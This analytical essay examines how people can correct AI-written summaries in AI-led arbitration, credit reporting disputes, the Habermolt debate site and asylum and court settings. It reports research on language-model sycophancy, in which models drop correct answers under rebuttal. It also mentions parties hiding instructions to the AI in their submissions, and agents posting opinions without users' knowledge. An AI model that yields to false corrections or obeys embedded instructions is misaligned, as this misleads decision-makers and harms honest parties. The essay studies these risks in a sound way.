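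The corrections a party can make depend on what the AI's summary is supposed to report. If it is supposed to report what a subcontractor argued in its submission, the subcontractor can correct a misreported argument or point out a missing page, but it can't replace a weak argument with a better one. If the summary is supposed to describe a claimant's present health, the office handling her claim should want to know if her condition has worsened since she applied, because even an accurate summary of the old application may be out of date.

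A party can exploit any confusion about the summary's purpose. If the summary is headed "Background" and mixes the parties' arguments with undisputed facts, the subcontractor can present a new factual claim as a correction to its argument, and the arbitrator may later treat that claim as agreed. Separate headings for each side's case and for agreed facts would make this harder. An edit could then move a statement into the agreed facts only if both firms accepted it.

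### When disputing becomes a business

Credit repair firms work on a much larger scale than witnesses, who correct one transcript at a time. The firms charge people to remove negative entries from their credit reports. Some of those entries are wrong, and removing them can help the customer. But because a credit bureau must delete an entry it can't verify in time, a firm can also dispute true entries and hope the lender fails to reply. In the model, the firm makes *g* large and relies on the deletion rule to raise *b*.

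In 2022, the FTC described a case against a Texas firm, Alex Miller Credit Repair. The firm allegedly charged customers $1,500 in advance, promised to raise their scores by 50 to 200 points, and filed false identity theft reports to explain their debts, usually without their knowledge. But the negative entries often stayed on customers' reports, and some customers said their scores had gone down. A federal judge issued an injunction. An institution that lets representatives submit corrections should send the party a copy, since the party may not know what someone has said in its name.

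Estimates of abuse depend heavily on who makes them. The Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents the credit bureaus, cites an analysis that classed 86 percent of 2020 complaints in the CFPB's portal as disputes about specific information in credit reports. The association takes this as a sign of credit repair firms' involvement, but honest people with errors in their reports would also dispute specific information. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, replies that companies flagged only about 3 percent of credit reporting complaints in 2024 as possibly coming from unauthorised third parties.

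The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) has newer figures, which cover complaints about all financial products. In 2025, companies returned about 469,800 complaints because they suspected fraud and 63,200 because they thought an unauthorised third party was involved. Together these were about 9 percent of the complaints the agency sent out. The CFPB blames "bad actors" who use language models and AI agents to flood the system with duplicate and spurious complaints.

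These figures are for suspected, not proven, fraud, and a single credit bureau accounted for more than 90 percent of the fraud returns. People often complain to all three bureaus about the same problem, so that bureau probably applied a different standard rather than attracting nearly all the fraud. The bureaus have also been too suspicious before. The CFPB (2023) noted its earlier finding that they had failed to review most complaints because they had concluded, without substantiation, that third parties were involved.

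Such suspicion harms people whose disputes are honest. ProPublica (2026) reports that Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, had a $240,000 student loan on her credit report that belonged to her former husband. Her score fell by roughly 85 points. She disputed the entry several times and sent a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she didn't owe the money. TransUnion answered one dispute with a postcard, saying it believed the request had not come from her. In January 2026, she sued all three credit bureaus.

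Experian resolved nearly 20 percent of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 but less than 1 percent in 2025, according to ProPublica's analysis. The bureaus say that many complaints are illegitimate. ProPublica points instead to the weakening of the CFPB under the Trump administration, and notes that Equifax, which had just agreed to a binding order on its handling of disputes, had no similar drop. Both explanations may be partly right, but a sudden increase in illegitimate complaints would not by itself explain why Experian's rate fell so sharply and Equifax's did not.

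The model shows why general suspicion is a poor defence. If reviewers can't tell true corrections from false ones, they accept both at the same rate, so *a* equals *b*. The condition for the total number of errors to fall is then *d·H* > *g*, which doesn't depend on the acceptance rate. With three true corrections and four false ones, accepting everything adds one error and accepting half adds half an error. Being stricter with everybody reduces the damage, but turning it into an improvement requires reviewers who can tell true corrections from false ones.

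Telling genuine disputes from false ones takes time. In 2021, TransUnion had 171 workers handling consumer disputes that covered 38 million items. That is about 222,000 items per worker, or roughly half a minute per item in a normal working year. Software presumably handled many of them, but half a minute isn't long enough to read a letter and check whether it is genuine.

An institution can speed this up by requiring a source for each factual change. Sheppard had one, so the requirement helps only if somebody reads what people send. It can also exclude honest parties. The subcontractor's case is that the supervisor gave an oral order, so there may be no document to attach. A workable rule would depend on what the edit says:

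- If the edit is about what the party argued, the party points to the passage in its submission.
- If the edit states a fact about the world, the party points to evidence in the file.
- If the party has no evidence beyond its own word, the summary attributes the claim to the party and doesn't present it as fact.

The third option allows for the subcontractor's oral order and reduces the incentive to lie, because a false claim enters the record only as the subcontractor's statement.

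Some institutions discourage people from submitting so many corrections. In February 2026, the CFPB added three warning pages to its complaint form, which tell people to dispute an error with the credit bureau and wait 45 days before they complain. The industry also wanted limits on the number of complaints from one internet address or phone number. The National Consumer Law Center objects that the law doesn't require people to go to the bureau first. It adds that about 30 percent of credit reporting complaints in 2024 concerned improper use of a report, which the dispute process isn't designed to handle. The warnings may also deter worried consumers more than firms that file thousands of complaints, since those firms will learn to click through them.

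A stranger can't easily submit thousands of corrections in a party check, because each case has known parties and usually a single summary. But a party with its own AI system could still produce two hundred edits to a one-page summary in a few seconds. An arbitrator may accept them all or ignore them all, and accepting them all rewards a party that has hidden a few lies among trivial improvements. The institution could ask parties to rank their edits by importance, and promise to examine only the first ten or so.

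### Criticism that softens before publication

In Britain, public inquiries often show people the draft passages that criticise them and invite a response before publication. This is called Maxwellisation, after the publisher Robert Maxwell. In 1971, government inspectors concluded that nobody could rely on him to run a publicly quoted company properly. He complained in court that they had not first shown him their criticisms. In *Maxwell v Department of Trade and Industry* (1974), the Court of Appeal ruled against him, holding that the inspectors had to put the main allegations to him during questioning but didn't have to show him their provisional conclusions. Inquiries adopted the practice anyway. Since 2006, the rules for inquiries set up by statute have required a warning letter and a reasonable chance to respond before a report makes a significant criticism of anyone.

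This check is one-sided by design. Someone the draft criticises can argue that it is too harsh, but the victims usually have no chance to argue that it is too mild. In the model's terms, the responses remove only harmful errors, and perhaps some harmful truths.

The best-known example of the delay this can cause is the inquiry into the Iraq war, which began in 2009 and reported in 2016. In 2015, while the inquiry was still waiting for responses, its chairman, Sir John Chilcot, defended the process as necessary for accuracy as well as fairness. He said some responses had led the inquiry to government documents it had not previously received.

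It is harder to establish whether Maxwellisation weakens reports, because the drafts normally stay secret. If a draft calls a decision "reckless" and the final report calls it "unwise", the inquiry may have corrected an unfair word or given in to a persistent lawyer. Publishing both versions would let readers judge, but would also publish the accusation that the person had successfully challenged. An inquiry could instead keep a confidential log of each change and the reason for it, and let an independent reviewer examine a sample.

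In a private arbitration, both parties can see every version, so secrecy is less of a problem, but a party could still soften the record by pressing for changes in tone. Suppose the contractor asks to change "refused to pay" in the summary to "declined to pay", and then to "questioned the invoice". No single change is false, but each one makes the dispute sound milder. A reviewer who looks at one edit at a time could accept them all, so it helps to compare the final version with the first draft as well as with the previous version.

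A party can also gain by delaying the case. The contractor keeps its $40,000 until the case ends, so it benefits from asking for more time to check the summary. A fixed deadline removes most of this advantage if the case then goes ahead with a note that the contractor did not respond. The deadline should be harder to extend for a party that benefits from waiting than for a claimant who needs the money.

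### When the AI rules on the corrections

The cheapest way to handle corrections is to send them back to the AI that wrote the summary. The values of *a* and *b* then depend on how that model responds when someone tells it that it is wrong. Language models are prone to sycophancy, which means giving way to the person they are talking to even when that person is mistaken.

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro mathematical and medical questions and then disputed their answers. The rebuttals argued for a wrong answer when the model had been right and for the right answer when it had been wrong. The models went from wrong to right in 43.5 percent of cases and from right to wrong in 14.7 percent.

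The second figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model started out wrong, so it is not the value of *b*. If the models had started out right in half of the cases, for example, they would have abandoned about 29 percent of their right answers. The test also used questions with known answers, whereas a model that summarises a building dispute has only the file, so it has less basis for keeping a date when the subcontractor corrects it.

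Rebuttals that cited a source produced the most changes from right to wrong. The rule that a party must support its factual edits could therefore make false changes more likely to succeed if the model accepts anything that looks like a reference. The system has to find the cited document in the file and check that it supports the edit.

How an institution presents a correction to the model also affects the result. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models endorsed a user's position more often when the user objected to their answer in the next turn of a conversation than when the models saw both answers at once and judged between them. Models were also more likely to accept an objection that contained detailed reasoning, even if its conclusion was wrong, and casual objections persuaded them more than formal criticism did. A correction box that works like a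 chat is therefore a poor choice, particularly when a party can write long and plausible explanations.

Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models under several turns of pressure in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn, Free-form Conversations*. Larger models and those trained for reasoning were less sycophantic. Adding one line that told a model to answer from a third person's point of view reduced sycophancy by as much as 63.8 percent, though this was the best result from one kind of test, debates.

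All of these models are now old, and an institution needs figures for the system it uses. It could take summaries with known errors, submit a mixture of true and false corrections, and count how many of each the system accepts. Both counts are needed because a model that rejects every correction has a *b* of zero but is useless. In the earlier example, a summariser that accepts every true correction and 90 percent of the false ones leaves 10.6 errors, more than if nobody had checked. A reviewer that accepts 90 percent of the true corrections and 20 percent of the false ones leaves 8.1 errors.

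Parties can also hide instructions to the AI in the documents they submit, so the system should treat everything a party sends as material to summarise and never as a command.

These results suggest that the summarising model should not rule on the edits itself. A second model could be given the relevant passage of the submission and both versions of the sentence, in random order and without being told which one the party wrote. It would have no earlier answer to stick to or give up, and it could not defer to the party. This should work well when the question is whether the sentence matches the submission, because the answer is in the text. But if the second model resembles the first, it may misread an awkward passage in the same way, and the party would lose twice because of the same error. A party that disagrees with the second model should be able to ask a clerk to read the passage.

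Neither a second model nor a clerk can decide whether the supervisor gave the order on 3 March, so the summary should include an edit on that point only as a claim attributed to the party who made it.

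## AI systems that ask people to confirm a summary

The subcontractor could already take its $40,000 claim to the AI Arbitrator, which the American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched in November 2025. The AAA first offered it for construction disputes between two parties who agree to use it and need no live witnesses, and has since extended it to commercial disputes. The AI summarises each side's case, invites corrections and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and issues. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes the AI Arbitrator as the first AI tool that a major arbitral institution has used to generate awards.

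On Habermolt, a public website, AI agents state people's opinions in political debates, and users can correct them afterwards. Other systems don't ask for corrections. The UK Home Office has tested AI summaries of asylum interviews on the officials who decide the claims, and some judges use AI to summarise case files.

| System | Does the person see the text the decision-maker uses? | Who rules on corrections? | What if the person doesn't respond? |
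|---|---|---|---|
| AI Arbitrator | Only part of it | Probably the human arbitrator | The case goes on |
| Habermolt | Yes, but only after the agent has posted it | The user | The opinion stays up and counts |
| Home Office pilot | Not as part of the process | Officials find and remove bad summaries | Nobody asks the applicant |
| A judge's own AI summary | Usually not | The judge | Nobody asks the parties |

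### From submission to award

The current version of the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) took effect on 18 February 2026. It sets the deadlines, and the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page explains what the software does at each stage. The subcontractor's case would go like this:

1. The subcontractor files a short outline of the dispute and pays $2,500. The contractor has ten business days to agree to the process.
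2. The subcontractor has ten business days to submit its arguments, evidence and legal authority. The contractor has ten to answer, and the subcontractor ten more to reply.
3. During this stage, the AI summarises each side's claims, exhibits and law, and that side confirms or edits the summary.
4. The AI then writes summaries of the whole case, both sides' positions and the key issues, with a timeline. The parties can comment on these.
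5. The AI prepares a summary and an analysis of each key issue for the human arbitrator, who can edit the summaries and give the AI feedback on the analyses.
6. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites it, and signs the final version.

The parties check the AI's work in both the third and fourth steps, but their powers differ. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitration Explained*, parties can edit the summaries of their claims, exhibits and law, but can only give feedback on the case narrative and timeline. This division is sensible. The subcontractor is the authority on what it argued, so it can replace "never approved" itself, but it shouldn't be able to rewrite a narrative that also describes the contractor's case.

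The AAA doesn't describe this division consistently, though. One part of its main page says that parties can "validate or edit" the narrative as well, but the rules mention only a right to "review and comment".

Letting a party edit the summaries of its exhibits is riskier. For example, the subcontractor could change the AI's description of an exhibit from "daily timesheets signed by the site supervisor" to "daily timesheets in which the site supervisor approved the extra work". This replaces a description of the document with an argument about what it proves. The rules don't give the contractor a right to see or answer such an edit, although the contractor may get a chance to object if the same wording reaches the narrative.

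### What happens to a correction

The rules allow the AI and the human arbitrator to consider only the positions, arguments and evidence in the parties' submissions. If the subcontractor uses the feedback stage to argue for the first time that the contractor benefited from the rerouted cables, the arbitrator should ignore that argument. This limit protects the contractor, which has no right to reply at that point, but it makes the distinction between a correction and a new argument very important.

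There is no rule for drawing that line or for deciding how much weight to give a comment. A general clause leaves gaps in the rules to the AAA or the human arbitrator, so the arbitrator probably decides. The arbitrator doesn't have to answer each comment or say in the award which ones made a difference, so a subcontractor that loses may not know whether the arbitrator rejected its correction or never read it.

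The February rules improved the process by having the AI draft the award after both the submission period and the feedback stage. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the version in force at the launch, had the AI prepare the draft once the submission period ended. Read literally, that meant the AI could have written it before anyone commented on the summaries. The AAA may always have waited for feedback, but the parties can now rely on it doing so.

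A party can't delay the case by not responding, because the award is due within five business days of the feedback deadline whether or not anyone has commented. But the rules don't specify whether silence counts as agreement with the summary, or whether anyone must tell the arbitrator that a party never looked at it.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) relies on both the parties and the arbitrator to catch errors. Its launch announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), calls the parties the first level of human oversight. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* says the human arbitrator is "ultimately responsible" for detecting and correcting any deficiencies. The arbitrator's review adds protection only if the arbitrator actually checks the summary. Suppose a summary has ten errors, and the party and the arbitrator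 would each independently catch 60 percent of them. Together they would miss 1.6 errors on average. If the arbitrator assumes the party has already checked the summary and only skims it, they could miss as many as four on average, or all ten if the party never opened it.

Within the same five business days, the arbitrator must read the comments, review the analysis of each issue and finish the award, unless the AAA grants an extension for exceptional circumstances. The rules allow ten business days for each submission but set no length for the feedback stage, so they don't guarantee the parties any minimum time to read.

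After the award, a party has ten business days to ask the arbitrator to fix clerical, typographical or calculation errors, such as $4,000 written instead of $40,000. The rules forbid the arbitrator to revisit the decision itself, even if the arbitrator misunderstood the subcontractor's argument because the summary misstated it. The feedback stage is therefore the party's last chance within the AAA's process to correct that kind of error.

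### What the parties never see

The parties see the AI's list of key issues, but they don't see its analysis of those issues or the draft award, the two texts most likely to shape the arbitrator's decision. The AI might overlook the subcontractor's signed timesheets and write in its analysis that "no document supports the alleged oral order". The subcontractor could then lose despite having corrected every line of its summary, because only the arbitrator could catch the error.

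Arbitrators may also read AI text that the parties haven't checked. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* from July 2026 mention an AI assistant that answers arbitrators' questions about the documents in a case. If the arbitrator asks whether the contractor ever approved the work and gets a wrong answer, the subcontractor probably won't know about the exchange.

Judges and arbitrators don't normally show the parties their drafts, because the losing side would treat a draft as an invitation to argue the case again. That is a good reason to keep the draft award private, but it applies less to the factual statements in the AI's analysis. The system could list the facts it relies on for each issue, with the page of the submission that supports each one, and leave out its conclusions. The subcontractor could then point to the missing timesheets without learning who was about to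 win.

The parties also can't tell how much the arbitrator changed. Travers Smith, another law firm, suggests that parties would be interested to know whether human review confirmed or overturned the AI's decision in each case. If an arbitrator approves nearly every draft, the system might be excellent or the arbitrator might be checking it too little, so it would also help to know how often arbitrators changed a draft because of a party's comment.

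### A summary that says there was no submission

The July release notes list some faults that the AAA had not yet fixed. A case's highlights page could wrongly indicate that the claimant had not submitted a position statement, or could fail to show the case summary. The AAA asks users who see either problem to get in touch, so that it can confirm that the arbitrator has all the relevant information.

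The AAA deserves credit for publishing these faults, which are a strong practical argument for having the parties check the summary. A subcontractor that had spent two weeks on its position statement would surely object to a summary saying it had filed nothing. An arbitrator might believe that summary, because under the rules a claimant's submission "may include" a written statement but need not include one.

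But the AAA would depend on the subcontractor opening the page, and a party without a lawyer may need the reminder more than most. The software can detect whether a file exists, so it could catch this error without asking anyone. Asking the parties to check is more useful for mistakes that only someone who knows the case would recognise.

The notes don't show how often these faults occurred, or whether they occurred in real cases or in testing. They also list earlier problems that the AAA had fixed. One could stop the system from processing a case before it produced anything for the parties to comment on. Another displayed different feedback deadlines on two screens, which is a serious flaw in a process that moves on without people who miss the deadline.

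### Do the parties feel heard?

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) presents the check as a way to help parties feel heard as well as to catch errors. In the AAA podcast episode *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, its then chief executive, Bridget McCormack, said the system summarises parties' claims, evidence and legal arguments, then asks, "Did I get it right?" She called this a "game changer" that busy courts could never provide, and cited research showing that people accept unfavourable outcomes more readily when they feel heard and understood.

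Most of that research concerns people who put their case to another person. The studies of paraphrasing are closer to what the AI Arbitrator does, and in one of them students felt no better understood when interviewers restated their answers. In the experiments with AI judges, a hearing made the process seem fairer, but nobody saw or corrected a summary. McCormack may still be right, because a detailed account of a party's own legal case, with a chance to correct it, could easily be more reassuring than a paraphrase in a short interview.

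McCormack was also speaking a week after the launch, when there was little experience to go on, and was partly predicting that parties would value this. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the system had not issued its first award by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. In the podcast, the AAA's chief operating officer, Frank Rossi, doubted that anybody wanted to be the first user.

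The AAA's public material on the service doesn't include the number of completed cases, the rate of corrections or a survey of parties. On its current page, the AAA says that "early results" show cases finishing 20 to 25 percent faster and costing at least 35 percent less. These figures, which cover only speed and cost, probably don't come from completed cases, because the AAA gave the same ones in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to "early testing".

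The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), a survey run with the legal research company Jus Mundi, reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. People who already trust AI are more likely to use it, so showing that trust grows with experience would require a study that follows the same people over time. Professionals who run or argue arbitrations also see the process differently from a small firm waiting to find out whether it will be paid, so the survey can't show whether such a firm would trust AI.

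Using records that its software presumably already creates, the AAA could report how many summaries parties edited, whether the edits restored something the AI had left out or changed the emphasis, and how many parties let the deadline pass. It could also send parties a short questionnaire between the feedback stage and the award to find out whether they felt understood before they knew who had won.

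Finding out whether the check improves awards would take much longer. Rossi said the AAA handles hundreds of documents-only construction cases a year. A test of decision accuracy like the one sketched earlier needs about 2,500 cases, so collecting them would take several years even if every party chose the AI Arbitrator. Testing the system on simulated disputes would be quicker. In *The AI Arbitrator*, an article on the AAA's own site, one supporter calls the service a worthwhile experiment, admits to not knowing whether AI can yet decide any kind of arbitral dispute, and says the only way to find out is "by trying". Somebody would need to publish the results for the experiment to answer that question.

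### Correcting an agent that has already spoken

Habermolt lets users correct an AI agent's account of their views without limit, but the agent doesn't wait for corrections before acting on that account. The agent interviews each user and records what it learns in a text file, which *Habermolt*, the report on the project, calls its memory. It then joins debates on a schedule, often without the user's knowledge. In each debate, it writes a short opinion on the user's behalf and ranks proposed group statements. The site uses these rankings to pick a winning statement with the Schulze method, as the Habermas Machine does.

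Users can edit the memory, the opinions and the rankings at any time, and the site recalculates the winner straight away. Each week, another language model also compares the agent's recent actions with each user's memory file and picks the one most likely to misrepresent the user, and the site emails the user about it.

By May 2026, 91 people had submitted at least one opinion through an agent hosted by the site, and only 8 of them (9 percent) had ever revised one. With so few people, the rate among similar users could plausibly be from about 5 to 16 percent. The 91 people were volunteers trying out a new website, with no money or legal rights at stake, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people would correct a benefits claim. But it shows that an edit button and a weekly reminder don't guarantee that people will check.

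There are signs that the agents didn't always represent people well, so the low revision rate may not be good news. The researchers measured how similar the opinions in each debate were, on a scale where 1 is the highest similarity. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is", although almost all the agents had a substantial file on their user. The language model was probably filling gaps with its own usual answer, although the users may have agreed with one another, and only 33 opinions came from topic interviews.

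Giving the agent more information about its user didn't seem to help. Opinions based on longer files were slightly more similar to the others in the same debate, though people with long files may be a less varied group. An institution can't assume that a long case file will produce a summary that fits the individual.

The few corrections that people explained to their agents are more informative than the overall rate. People left 15 such comments in 12 exchanges, about half of them after a one-off email that pointed users to opinions likely to be wrong. Some users objected that the agent had put their view too strongly. One changed a description of AI from "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure". Others wanted a second consideration added, and one found the text too complicated.

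The first two complaints may come from the agent's instructions. The designers wanted to avoid bland, balanced answers, so they told the agent to open with a clear claim and banned "however", "on the other hand" and any other hedge. Users then put the qualifications back. Habermolt's agents apparently had the opposite problem to the one described earlier, in which an AI writes vague sentences to win approval. A summariser told to be decisive could make a subcontractor's cautious argument sound reckless.

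Users saved a revised opinion in 9 of the 12 exchanges, though in 2 of those they had to make substantial changes by hand. They gave up in the other 3. In one of these 3, a user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent added the point but kept its conclusion in favour of world government, and the user left without accepting the new version. Besides sycophancy, then, an AI that handles corrections to its own text risks adding the words of an objection without addressing its substance.

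### A fixed error or a changed mind

When a Habermolt user edits an opinion, the site doesn't record why. The agent may have misrepresented the user, or the user may have changed their mind after reading the other opinions. The researchers suggest asking people to choose between "my agent got this wrong" and "I have changed my mind".

Whether a user's edit corrects the agent's mistake or reflects a change of mind affects what should happen to older opinions. Suppose an agent has said in 30 debates that its user opposes open-source AI, and the user now edits one of those opinions to support it. If the agent was wrong from the start, the other 29 opinions are wrong too. If the user has since changed their mind, all 30 were accurate when the agent wrote them, and rewriting the old ones would falsify the record, at least in debates that have already ended.

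The site currently doesn't correct the other 29 in either case. An edit usually updates the agent's memory, which affects what it writes in future, but the user must find and change each past opinion separately. This takes more work when the agent is more active. A benefits office could have the same problem if it copied an AI summary into a medical referral, a letter to a landlord and a later review. If the claimant corrected the original, the error would remain in the other three documents, and the claimant might not know about any of them. To prevent this, the office would need to record where it copied each statement and send corrections to the same places.

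In an arbitration, a party has a stronger reason to answer falsely when asked why it is editing the summary. If the arbitrator accepts only corrections, a subcontractor with a new argument will call it a correction.

### Summaries that officials and judges keep to themselves

The Home Office piloted an AI tool that summarizes interview transcripts for the officials who decide asylum claims. Applicants had no part in checking the summaries, though they have far more to lose than Habermolt users. According to the department's 2025 evaluation, the tool saved about 23 minutes per case, but 9 percent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the department removed them from the pilot.

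The 9 percent figure covers both summaries with factual errors and summaries without references. A summary without references may be accurate but hard to verify, so the share with known factual errors could be well below 9 percent. But the figure includes only faults that somebody found. An official could catch an error in the summary by comparing it with the transcript. Only the applicant would be likely to notice an interpreter's mistake in the transcript itself.

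Letting applicants check the interview transcript is not enough, because the AI writes the summary afterwards and can introduce new errors. If an interpreter needed half an hour to go through the summary with the applicant, the check would take more time than the tool saves. The Home Office could then reasonably decide not to use summaries and have officials read the transcripts instead. It could also show officials the relevant transcript passage beside each sentence of the summary, although this wouldn't reveal what the summary leaves out or any mistakes in the transcript.

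People may know even less about summaries that judges make for themselves. Official guidance for judges in England and Wales says AI may be useful for summarising large bodies of text, but that judges should take care that the summary is accurate. It also says judges don't generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. A litigant could therefore lose because an AI left out a key argument, and see only a judgment that doesn't mention it.

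The Canadian Judicial Council's 2024 guidelines forbid judges from delegating their decisions to a computer program. That protects the judge's role, but a judge who decides alone can still rely on a misleading summary. Judges have long used clerks' memos that the parties never see, so it would be odd to require disclosure to the parties every time a judge asks an AI to look up a date. The case for disclosure is much stronger when the judge reads an AI summary instead of the submissions.

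Waiting until a hearing to verify AI summaries can also disrupt a case. In a 2026 case, the Federal Court of Australia vacated a hearing to give someone time to verify AI summaries. Losing a hearing date is better than deciding a case on false information, but a check built into the timetable would usually cause less disruption. It would also let the court decide in advance whether each side should verify its own material or the other side's.

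Without such a check, a party may struggle to prove that AI affected the decision. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discusses an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an arbitral award because the arbitrator relied too heavily on AI. It raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance if the award contained no glaring errors, such as invented sources.

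Parties who use the AI Arbitrator know that AI is involved and agree in advance that it will make a preliminary decision, so it is harder for them to object later to the use of AI as such. But the summaries give them some evidence if something goes wrong, while a litigant whose judge used a private summary has only the judgment. For example, if the subcontractor corrected "never approved" during the feedback stage and the award repeats it as an undisputed fact, the subcontractor can show what the summary said, what correction it gave the arbitrator, and when.
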